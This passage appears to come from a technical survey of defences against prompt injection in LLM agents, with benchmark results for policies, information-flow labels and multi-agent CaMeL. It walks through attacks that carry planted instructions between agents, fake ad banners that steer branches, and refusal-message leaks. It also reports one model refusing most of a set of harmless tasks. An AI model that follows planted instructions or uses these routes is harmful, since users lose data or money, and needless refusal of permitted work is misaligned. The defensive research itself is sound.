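The AgentDojo columns cover all 949 pairs of tasks and attacker goals, but the Toolathlon columns cover only 40 attacks on 20 tasks, so the differences between models on Toolathlon are uncertain. Tiffany and colleagues ran all 212 Toolathlon attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in that run Sapien blocked 64.6% of them and the tool list blocked 32.4%.

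AgentDojo makes tool lists look effective because its attacks often need a tool unrelated to the user's task. Tool lists block only about a third of attacks that use the same tools as the task, and rules about the order and arguments of calls matter much more against those attacks.

Sapien's results aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates, because in its test every attack would succeed against an agent without a policy. Under Sapien, 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks remained possible. Only 1.0% succeeded against Progent, but those attacks had to get GPT-4o to follow their instructions as well as get past the policy.

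### The attacks that survive

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien did not block into three classes:

| Class | Example | Share on AgentDojo | Share on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | False content in a file that the agent is supposed to write | 82.1% | 84% |
| Permissive reading | A visit to a web page the attacker chose | 16.1% | – |
| Imprecise policy | A check on the folder of a file but not on its name | 1.8% | 16% |

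In most semantic attacks, the agent makes the right calls in the right order, and the harm is in the text it writes. The class also includes tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker can write to. One attack goal in AgentDojo is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, which takes no tool call. This goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark.

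Sapien often deliberately leaves read-only tools unrestricted because the agent may need a page or file that nobody foresaw. Tighter limits would block these attacks but could also stop legitimate tasks.

Only the imprecise policies result from using the policy language poorly. In one AgentDojo case, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient had to be. In another, a misspelled parameter name left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's documentation would have caught the misspelling.

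Like other tool-call monitors, Sapien works poorly with tools that can do almost anything. Tiffany and colleagues therefore disabled Toolathlon's Python tool for every agent, including those without a policy, and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands could run.

### Lost tasks and added time

With Sapien, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

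Most losses occurred because the policy's author could not see the data. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". In another case, a judge refused to change a "standing order" for rent because the bank had stored it as a single payment.

Agents recovered from refusals much more easily on the longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of refused calls within one retry, while on AgentDojo only 17 of 54 refused calls led to an allowed one. Those refusals mostly concerned the one payment or email that the task required, so the agent had no other way to finish it.

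The main cost is time:

| | AgentDojo, range over four models | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a tool list | 18–23 s | 28 s |
| Writing a Sapien policy | 43–100 s | 148 s |
| Whole task without a policy | 12–62 s | 548 s |
| Whole task with Sapien | 66–144 s | 679 s |

Filling a hole takes another 74 to 196 seconds, but an ordinary check during the run takes less than a millisecond. On Toolathlon, the agent partly made up for the delay. In tasks it completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20% fewer rounds of planning with Sapien, probably because the policy also served as an outline of the task. A wait of a minute or more is hard to justify for a short, harmless request but matters less for a task that already takes ten minutes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight defences, those that restrict the agent's actions used up to three times the resources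 of an unprotected agent.

### When one model writes the policy for another

Tiffany and colleagues restrict one language model with rules written by another, and often use the same model for both jobs. They justify this arrangement, which may seem circular, on the grounds that the policy-writing model reads only the request and the tool documentation and has a single, limited job, while the agent reads hostile text over many steps and can drift away from its task. They compare the arrangement to a program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then reads data from the network.

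An attacker can therefore influence the policy only through holes, but the model can still make mistakes on its own. If the policy is too narrow, a legitimate task fails and the user finds out, but a policy that is too broad goes unnoticed until an attack exploits the gap. The attacker cannot cause such a mistake but can send the same message to thousands of users and benefit wherever one has occurred. Sapien has the model criticise and correct its first draft, but no part of the system can prove that the final policy matches what the user meant.

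Some requests are too ambiguous for a precise policy. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker. Sapien does not ask the user which Bob they meant. It also assumes, unlike ACE, that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### Filling in rules without reading untrusted text

*Trident* describes a way to adapt a policy during the run without showing untrusted text to the model that writes the policy. Its policies are also automata with saved values. An administrator writes some rules in advance, each with a blank in it, and the policy-writing model selects the ones that suit the request.

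Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice from the team account. The payment rule permits one payment of at most $5,000 and leaves the recipient's account number blank. Ordinary code fills in the blank, using only an account number from the company's vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up. But if an attacker has added a claim to the email that the caterer's bank details have changed, the new account number fails the check because it came from the email. The rule expires once the agent has paid.

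If no rule covers a call, the monitor can ask the user to approve it, but the user cannot override the administrator's general policy. *Trident* combines this approach with planner isolation by also hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the calls.

On ReplanInject, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, compared with 34% to 69% for Progent. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs if the user approved every request, and in none if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Users had to answer about one request per run. On the 18 tasks in which the content decides what actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. In a sample of 48 failed runs, the most common cause was that the planning model chose the wrong record, value or tool. Only one failed because the agent needed text that Trident had withheld.

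## Returns, nested calls and agents that call other agents

A shadow stack checks that a function returns to the place it was called from. In an ordinary agent, a tool's result always goes to the model's context, so a literal shadow stack would never find a mismatch. An attacker instead influences what the model does after reading the result.

That influence lasts as long as the text stays in the context. *AgentSys* reports that, in four-step AgentDojo runs with an undefended agent, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the injected text was in the first tool result, 15.4% when it was in the second, 5.9% when it was in the third and none when it was in the fourth. An injection in an early result gives the attacker several chances to redirect the task.

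### A protected record of pending tasks

Suppose the office worker asks the assistant to forward the Acme invoice to accounting and also to pay a colleague's salary. Both jobs call `find_contact`, so the permitted graph has the same shared-node problem as a learned graph. As with the returns from `sort`, the graph does not record which job made the call, so a hostile message read during the invoice job can lead the agent from `find_contact` to `send_money`.

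The harness could keep the missing information in a stack of pending tasks. During the lookup for the invoice, the stack would look like this, with the latest task at the top:

| Pending task | Called by | Permitted when it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact | Forward the invoice | – |
| Forward the invoice | The worker's request | `forward_mail` to accounting, then finish |
| The worker's request | – | Start the salary job, then finish |

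When the lookup ends, the harness removes the top entry and resumes the invoice job, which permits only `forward_mail`. A call to `send_money` fails the check, although the agent may make that call later, after the salary job's own lookup. The model can request calls but cannot write to the stack. Sapien's automaton can also keep a fixed number of jobs separate, but tasks that can start other tasks to any depth need a stack.

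The record would protect only the place where a task resumes. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) points out that a shadow stack leaves data variables and function pointers unprotected. Similarly, the harness could resume the invoice job at the right step but with a fake invoice.

Agents that work in parallel may also finish in any order, so the harness would need a table of tasks with identifiers instead of a stack. It should accept each identifier only once, so that an attacker can't reuse an old one. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the corresponding attack on programs with cryptographically signed return addresses, in which the attacker replaces the current return address with a valid one from an earlier call.

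No published defence seems to check an agent's resumptions against a protected record of callers. The idea of a shadow stack for agents is therefore inferred from how programs work, and nobody has measured how well it would perform.

### Systems that keep part of this record

For a single agent with a fixed plan, the plan interpreter's call stack already protects returns. When `search_mail` returns in a CaMeL plan, the interpreter stores the result in a variable and continues at the next line. An attacker who controls every character of the result cannot change that position, because the interpreter keeps it in its own memory. One copy of the return position is enough, as in Abadi and colleagues' version of the shadow stack. That copy is harder to protect in compiled programs. According to *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, production systems hide the shadow stack at a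 random address, which is not secure.

An agent without a fixed plan can have a call stack too. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that helps agents follow company procedures. Each entry holds a procedure, the step it has reached, its variables and where in the caller its result belongs. The model signals calls and returns through a special tool, and each return resumes the caller at its next step.

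This is close to the record described above, but without enforcement. When an agent skips a check or makes a call out of turn, the runtime logs it and lets the agent continue, because blocking works badly when customers change their minds or evidence arrives in a different order. On 125 banking tasks, the stack raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 86.4% to 92.8% but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 75.2% to 48.8%. The tests measured how well agents followed procedures and did not include prompt injection.

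A return can also restore the caller's context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents. Its `fork` operation saves the conversation, runs a subtask, restores the saved conversation and returns only the subtask's result. Any hostile text the subtask read disappears from the context unless the result contains it. The result carries a label for its source, and if the program puts the result into a later prompt, the label spreads to the whole conversation.

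*AgentSys* also isolates subtasks, but its guarantee is weaker. Before a tool runs, the main agent declares which fields the answer should contain, and a separate worker reads the tool's output and fills them in. Ordinary code then checks only that the answer is valid JSON, so a text field can still carry the attacker's words to the main agent. If a worker tries to make another call with outside effects, a language model compares that call with the user's request and a trace of earlier calls. The trace excludes raw tool output but includes the calls' arguments, some of which a worker may have written after reading hostile text.

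With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, isolation alone reduced attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%. The full system reduced it to 0.8%.

Some systems track delegation for purposes other than checking where a task resumes. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) records which agent started which subtask, how the subtask ended and how its parent used the result. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes permissions that pass along a chain of agents, with software outside the models enforcing them.

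*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, the closest match in name to the shadow stack, on which it is loosely based. A small language model keeps a summary of security-relevant events and uses it to judge each proposed call. The system reduced the success rate of *STAC*'s tool-chaining attacks from 100% to 8.3%. Wang and colleagues say it is not equivalent to a shadow stack, because no exact test exists for malicious intent and the agent's behaviour can influence the summary.

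### Three protected agents, hijacked together

Delegation makes returns more dangerous because one agent's output can become another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools, and each child treats its parent as its user. In their example, an orchestrator divides work between a database agent, which can query records, and a notification agent, which can send email and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL with no policies, so each has control-flow integrity on its own.

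The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's plan is:

```
info = database_agent("Retrieve all job applicant information")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
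```

The attack works as follows:

1. The database agent runs its planned query and returns the records, including the planted instruction. Its planner never sees them.
2. The orchestrator stores the records in `info` and has its quarantined model summarise them. Its plan does not change either, but the instruction survives in the summary.
3. The orchestrator joins the summary to its message for the notification agent.
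4. The notification agent's planner reads the whole message as a trusted request and writes a plan with two calls, one to message Julie and one to email the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for an attack in which untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. When they ran the attack with GPT-5.2 in all three agents, the notification agent sent the email.

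A record of pending tasks would not have stopped the attack, because every child returned to the right caller and the orchestrator made exactly the calls in its plan. The failure is more like the code injection that W⊕X prevents, since the attacker's data ended up where a program should be.

Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that need to hijack an agent through its own tools. In another test, hostile text in a public database was meant to make the database agent query a private database, but the attack failed in all five trials.

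### When separate protection must fail

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the example is not a special case. They consider a tree of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their claim is that such a system does not have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does. The proof needs an assumption about what users can ask for:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
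- For any two of an agent's tools, and any input to the first, some request makes the agent call the first with that input and then the second with arguments that depend on the first result.

Child agents count as tools here, and the two tools may be the same. Let *A* be the agent whose tool *T* returns untrusted data. The tree has at least two agents, so *A* has a child or a parent.

If *A* has a child *B*, the second condition means that some request makes *A* call *T* and then call *B* with an instruction that depends on *T*'s result. *B*'s planner therefore reads untrusted data as its instruction.

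If *A* has a parent *B*, the first condition guarantees that some request *q* makes *A* call *T* and return the result. The second guarantees that some request makes *B* call *A* with *q*, then call *A* again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. This time, *A*'s own planner reads the untrusted data.

In both cases, the plan for the whole system depends on something the attacker wrote, which the definition of control-flow integrity rules out.

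The assumption is mild for general-purpose agents that send each other free text. "Read this page and tell the mail agent to send Bob a summary" is an ordinary request, and it meets the second condition for those two tools. But the condition must hold for every pair of tools and every input. A company could build a system that violates the assumption, for example by letting the orchestrator send its payment agent only an invoice number and one of three fixed commands, and the claim would not apply to that system.

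The claim also covers only what some request makes possible, not whether a particular request is unsafe or whether an attack will succeed.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a child agent two arguments. One is a message that the child's planner reads, and the other is a set of variables that it does not. In the applicant example, the orchestrator's last step becomes:

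```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent writes its plan from the message alone:

```
text = get_variable("summary")
send_slack_message("Julie", text)
```

The planted instruction may still reach Julie as part of the text, but it cannot add an email to the plan.

The orchestrator's planner might still put the summary in the message, so the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each variable's record of sources when the variable passes to another agent, so that an operator's policies can apply across the whole system.

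The security argument starts with the user's request, which fixes the top agent's plan. Every message in that plan comes from trusted information, so each child's plan does too, and so on down the tree. Replacing each call to a child with the child's own plan gives one large plan for the whole system. This resembles making a separate copy of a function for each caller, which fails for recursive programs but works here because no agent in a tree can call an agent above it. Branch steering is still possible, since a tool's result may determine which of two prepared messages a parent sends.

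The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking sources correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if an untrusted number is small. If the number is large, that line never runs and CaMeL still treats the variable as trusted, although its value now depends on the number. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a string. This second flaw would be more serious if multi-CaMeL still had it, because agents often build messages this way.

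The design assumes that each child agent starts with a fresh context for every call. A child that retains context from earlier conversations may already have untrusted text in it when the new message arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that share memory, communicate as peers or exchange messages through queues to future work.

### Attack results on MultiAgentDojo

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. It keeps the original tasks and attacker goals but divides each suite's tools among two to four child agents under an orchestrator. The Workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and the cloud drive. Without CaMeL, five models completed 71.7% of the tasks on average, compared with 71.0% in the original benchmark, so the split did not make the tasks harder overall.

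The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is about nine attacks in 4,745. All of them used boundary laundering, so multi-CaMeL fixed the problem it was meant to fix. But AgentDojo's attacker goals were written before this weakness was known, and an attacker who designed text to stay effective when passed between agents might succeed much more often against agents that are protected separately. The worked example and the proof are stronger reasons to adopt multi-CaMeL than the difference in averages.

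### How much work the agents still complete

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that nobody could complete because the data did not exist, which left 112. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks:

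| Model | AssetOps: no CaMeL | AssetOps: each agent | AssetOps: multi-CaMeL | Dojo: no CaMeL | Dojo: each agent | Dojo: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
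| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Running CaMeL in each agent lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average. This average includes a 16.1-point drop for GPT-4.1 and small gains, probably noise, for two other models.

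The repair lowered scores more on MultiAgentDojo, by a further 8.7 points on average. Fable 5 scored low there because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Most failures occurred because an agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. In others, a child agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the parent continued with its plan. A harness that recorded what the parent had asked for could catch some of these substitutions when the child returned.

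Peters-Gill and colleagues count one MultiAgentDojo task as completed with multi-CaMeL despite this weakness. The user wants feedback sent to two people about their websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's planner could not read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance and praised one site's "clean design".

Other measurements from 2026 show that CaMeL's effect on task completion varies widely, even for a single agent. DeepMind's own test in 2025 found that CaMeL lowered completion on AgentDojo by only seven points. *AgentSys* reports a drop from 63.5% to 30.0% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

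Policies reduce task completion further. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on reduced both figures to 37.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so a deployment that needs them would probably have a larger drop in task completion than the table suggests.

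The largest losses occur when the agent has to plan as it goes. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks, each of which also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. Undefended agents completed 10% to 60% of them, depending on the model. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models tested, while DRIFT, which can change its plan during the run, completed 12% to 37%.

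## Checking arguments and data as well as order

An attacker can do serious damage without causing a forbidden transition. In the Acme example, a hijacked run can make only the two permitted calls, `search_mail` and then `forward_mail`, and still send the company's mail to an address from the attacker's message. A monitor that checks only the order of calls would allow both.

### Attacks that stay on the graph

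Programs have the same weakness. In the return-oriented example, the attacker chained three gadgets to change the flag that records whether the user has logged in. If the overflow can overwrite that flag directly, the attacker needs no gadgets. The program then reads the flag and takes the branch for logged-in users, which its control-flow graph permits.

In 2015, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues named a general form of this attack control-flow bending. The attacker corrupts data so that the program follows legal edges to a harmful result. For example, a call to the standard function `printf` is legal almost anywhere in a C program, but it can read and write memory if the attacker controls its format string and arguments. Carlini and colleagues found that such attacks still worked on most of the programs they tested, even under the most precise graph that static analysis could enforce without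 breaking the program. Adding a shadow stack stopped some of them.

Data-oriented programming, which Hong Hu and colleagues described in 2016, works without changing the program's path. Its gadgets are ordinary instructions on a legal path, such as one that adds one variable to another. The attacker finds a loop containing some of these gadgets and corrupts the variables they use on each pass, so that the same code performs a different operation each time. In some real programs, this lets the attacker perform any computation.

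This kind of attack is easier against an agent. The agent already runs in a loop, and its model fills in each tool's arguments from whatever it has read, so the attacker needs no memory error. Some of the earlier designs check arguments as well as the order of calls. Learned input patterns and Sapien's predicates mostly test the value itself, while CaMeL's labels record where the value came from.

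### Branch steering

Hostile data can also determine which branch of a fixed plan runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss this "branch steering" in their work on multi-agent CaMeL but do not measure it. They take the term from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The planner in this design, CaMeL-NOVA, has no access to the screen, so its plan must include branches for many possible screens in advance. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and the plan tests that description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible" and takes the matching branch. An average plan contains 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Most of the AgentDojo branches depend only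 on values inside the plan, so an attacker has little opportunity for branch steering on that benchmark.

Foerster and colleagues built two attacks on the vision model. The first places a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Nearly every browsing plan has a branch that closes cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The second changes the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returns coordinates chosen by the attacker, with a plausible explanation.

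They then tried two defences. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught the fake banner in static Google advertisements but not in HTML5 ones, where the attacker can rewrite that code. Asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer did not stop the pixel attack, even with settings that produced many false alarms. The confirmation step also raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. These experiments show that branch steering is feasible but don't measure how often it succeeds across tasks.

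STEER-Bench, the benchmark behind the high success rates reported earlier, covers more tasks, but many of its cases involve a corrupted value rather than the choice of branch. Attacks on CaMeL-NOVA succeeded in 96% of the cases that altered a field, 88% of those that altered a destination, and 40% of those that tried to use one branch's permissions in another. They also succeeded in 89% of the cases meant to add an action outside the plan, even though a fixed plan should prevent such additions. This is probably because a plan can specify a click on a button but not what the button does.

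#### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues designed their defence, COBRA, to address this problem. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner writes a branching plan that limits which sites and tools the agent may use on each branch and which values it may send. During the run, two proxies check outgoing web requests and tool calls against the limits of the current branch. They do not check clicks, because a click can open a preview or submit a payment.

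In the earlier example, where the assistant should pay an invoice only if it is under €500, COBRA could limit the payment branch to Acme's known account and a maximum of €500. A fake total might still trigger the payment, because the proxies do not check whether the branch's condition is true. But the attacker could not redirect the money or raise the payment above €500. If the user's permission depends on something that only untrusted content can establish, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it commits to a plan.

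With COBRA running, no attack succeeded in STEER-Bench's 199 attack cases. When the protection each case tested was switched off, 174 succeeded. COBRA blocked legitimate work in 4 of 138 runs. In a separate check of 30 cases, the planner wrote correct limits in 28, overly strict limits in one, and limits that allowed an unauthorised operation in one. COBRA's protection therefore depends on how a language model interprets the request, as Sapien's does.

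The proxies also need descriptions of each site's operations to determine what a web request does. Without them, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. In a test of this setup on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, 14 of the 19 attacks that made an unauthorised request stayed on a permitted site and succeeded. With the descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19. It still cannot check a price that appears on the screen but not in the request.

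Committing to a plan still reduces utility. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts per task, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model.

### Labels on data

COBRA sets its limits in advance. Other systems follow data through the run and decide at each call whether its origin is acceptable. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to each value. The integrity label *I* indicates how far the system trusts the value's source, and the confidentiality label *C* indicates how sensitive the value is. A value *v* computed from sources *s₁*, …, *sₙ* takes the most cautious label of each kind:

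*I*(*v*) = min *I*(*sᵢ*), and *C*(*v*) = max *C*(*sᵢ*)

A policy for `forward_mail` could require that the recipient's address have high integrity and that the recipient have clearance for the message. An address taken from a stranger's email has low integrity, so the policy blocks the forward even though the calls are in the correct order. If the agent first passes the address through a formatting tool, the result keeps the low-integrity label.

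CaMeL can enforce the same restrictions with its own labels. It mainly differs from FIDES in that it fixes the whole plan at the start, while FIDES returns to the planner after every step, with the tool outputs hidden. Foerster and colleagues adapted both systems to computer use and compared them on 60 tasks. With one attempt per task, FIDES completed 33.3% and CaMeL 41.7%. With five attempts, they were almost equal, at 66.7% and 65.0%. But FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, because it sends the planner the full history again at each step.

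*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three models, the worst group of WASP attacks succeeded 23.8% to 40.5% of the time against agents using FIDES, compared with 4.8% to 19.1% against undefended agents. A defence that restricts calls should rarely make attacks more successful, so the result may reflect how the researchers adapted FIDES to web tasks. They also report attack success of up to 36.1% against CaMeL in the worst group on AgentDojo, where other researchers found almost none. Their comparisons between defences are therefore weaker evidence than their comparisons of PACE with an undefended agent.

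### A dependency graph over the run

Labels are harder to use in an ordinary agent, where one model reads every tool result and then writes the next call. Any earlier text could have influenced any argument, so the cautious rule soon marks everything as untrusted. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the actual dependencies by treating the record of the run as a program.

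Their system builds a dependency graph before each tool call takes effect. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, and the agent looks up their addresses. A language model infers from the run that the user's request led the agent to choose `send_email` and that the lookup supplied the recipients. The system adds one edge for each dependency. It also uses a registry of tools to add effects that do not appear in the run, such as the local folder that `git_clone` creates.

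The system then assigns integrity and confidentiality levels to the nodes and passes them along the edges. If a low-integrity source leads to a node that requires high integrity, the system stops the run. In the Acme example, the edge from the attacker's message to the recipient would trigger this check, even though the user's request accounts for the choice of tool.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced attack success from 41% to 3%, while utility without attacks fell from 73% to 72%. A simple filter that chose the permitted tools in advance reduced attack success to 6%, so most of the improvement on this benchmark did not require a dependency graph. When AgentArmor detects an attack, it stops the whole run, so the user's task fails. Its false alarm rate averaged 2% with GPT-4o. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the rate averaged 8% and reached 19% for one type of attack.

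The weak point is the model that infers the edges. It reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker could try to make it wrongly infer that an address came from the user. Wang and colleagues describe the system as insensitive to adaptive attacks, but their reported AgentDojo tests use the benchmark's standard attacks, which do not target this model.

### Provenance for each argument

PACE finds the source of an argument by comparing values instead of using a model. Before each call, it freezes the arguments and looks for each one among the values it has recorded from the user, tools, files and memory. If a recipient matches an address from an email, PACE links that argument to the email. It also recognises protected values, such as passwords, in a fixed set of encodings. It can miss a protected value that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

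PACE then makes two separate checks:

- The path check looks for a route from an untrusted or protected value, through this call, to an unsafe effect. If there is one, PACE proposes to cut it, usually by blocking the call.
- The authority check compares the call's concrete effects with permissions derived from the user's request. These permissions cover the operation, target, arguments, budget and expiry.

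Li and colleagues tested the checks separately on part of their data with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

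The path check stopped every attack in these two tests but also nearly all useful work. On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend heavily on what the agent reads, it proposed blocking 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Untrusted data influences most of an agent's useful work, so a rule that forbids this influence is far too strict. The complete system restores a blocked call if the authority check approves it, and that check provides most of the security.

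Across the full AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the worst attack group from 100% to 8.1%, while utility fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. PACE was much less effective on one version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded with the same model, compared with 50.5% without a defence. Li and colleagues also let an attacker adapt to the defence on 30 AgentDojo cases whose goals lay outside the user's authority. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. Zero successes in 30 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

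The paper's proof covers a stricter configuration than the one in these tests. When the tested version restores a blocked call, it reopens the path from the untrusted value to the effect. The guarantee that no such path exists then no longer holds, even if the call is authorised.

### Information in a refused call

Blocking a call can itself reveal information. Suppose a planted message tells the assistant to open a file called `acme_takeover` and then email an outside address. The monitor blocks the first call and reports "permission denied" instead of "file not found". This reveals that the file exists, and the assistant can include that fact in the email. The email contains nothing from the file, so a label on returned data would not stop it.

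Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes this attack and a defence called the Agentic Reference Monitor. The monitor keeps a graph of calls, results and individual fields within results. It also records each refused call and draws an edge from the refusal to the next call, on the assumption that the refusal may have influenced it. The monitor then blocks a call in either of two cases:

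- One of the call's sources, however far back, falls below the required level of trust.
- A path leads to the call from an earlier refusal.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three hand-built attacks, each designed to exploit a specific gap in a simple baseline that only checked whether each value had appeared earlier in the run. The first was the leak through a refusal. The second passed text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool before sending it on. The third used a contact record with a trustworthy name but an untrustworthy email address. The monitor blocked all three, in less than a millisecond each, and the baseline blocked none. Chinaei did not run a benchmark or measure false alarms.

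False alarms could be common, because the rule treats any call made directly after a refusal as suspect. Taken literally, the published algorithm would stop the agent completely, because it blocks the call after a refusal, records that as another refusal, and so blocks the next call too. A practical version would probably apply the rule only to calls that send information out. The rule would also conflict with Sapien, which explains each refusal so that the agent can correct its call and try again. A fixed, uninformative error message would leak less information but make it harder for the agent to correct its call.

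### Separate authority for fields, effects and calls

The systems above mainly ask where data came from or what the request permits. Context-to-Execution Integrity, the design by Santos-Grueiro introduced earlier, requires a positive source of authority for each part of a call. Let *W* stand for text an attacker may have written, *X* for a field that affects what the tool does, and *D* for a value that trusted code has checked and released for that field. The rule is that *W* may influence *X* only along the path

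*W* → *D* → *X*

Suppose a coding agent reads a test log that blames a failure on `src/parse.py`, and proposes a patch to that file. An attacker may have influenced the log. The call then goes through six steps:

1. The harness converts the proposed call to a standard form and records it with the state of the repository, the policy version and a one-time number. This record is the action manifest.
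2. The gate checks every protected field. The choice of tool and operation must come from trusted information. The file path came from the log, so trusted code checks that it lies inside the permitted part of the repository and releases it for the path field only. The log cannot fill the field that says whether someone approved the change.
3. The gate works out the exact effect of the patch: which files change, and their contents and permissions before and after. A validator must authorise that exact effect, because a patch to the right file can still do harm.
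4. The gate looks for permission to make this call at all. The permission covers details such as the number of retries, the order of calls and an expiry time, so a line in the log saying "run this again" has no authority.
5. A ledger uses up the permission and issues a lease for this one manifest.
6. The tool runs only with that lease. If the call has changed since the checks, its hash no longer matches the manifest and the gate rejects it.

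A sequence check could enforce part of the fourth step but none of the second or third. Tying all the permissions to one manifest also stops an attacker from combining permissions that trusted code granted for different actions, such as approval of a patch for one version of the repository and a lease for another.

Santos-Grueiro compared the full design with partial versions on 20 constructed attacks. A version that approximated tracking the source of each argument blocked 12. A version with per-field permissions but no ledger blocked 10, and one with a ledger but no field check blocked 8. The full design blocked all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

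#### What the test counts leave out

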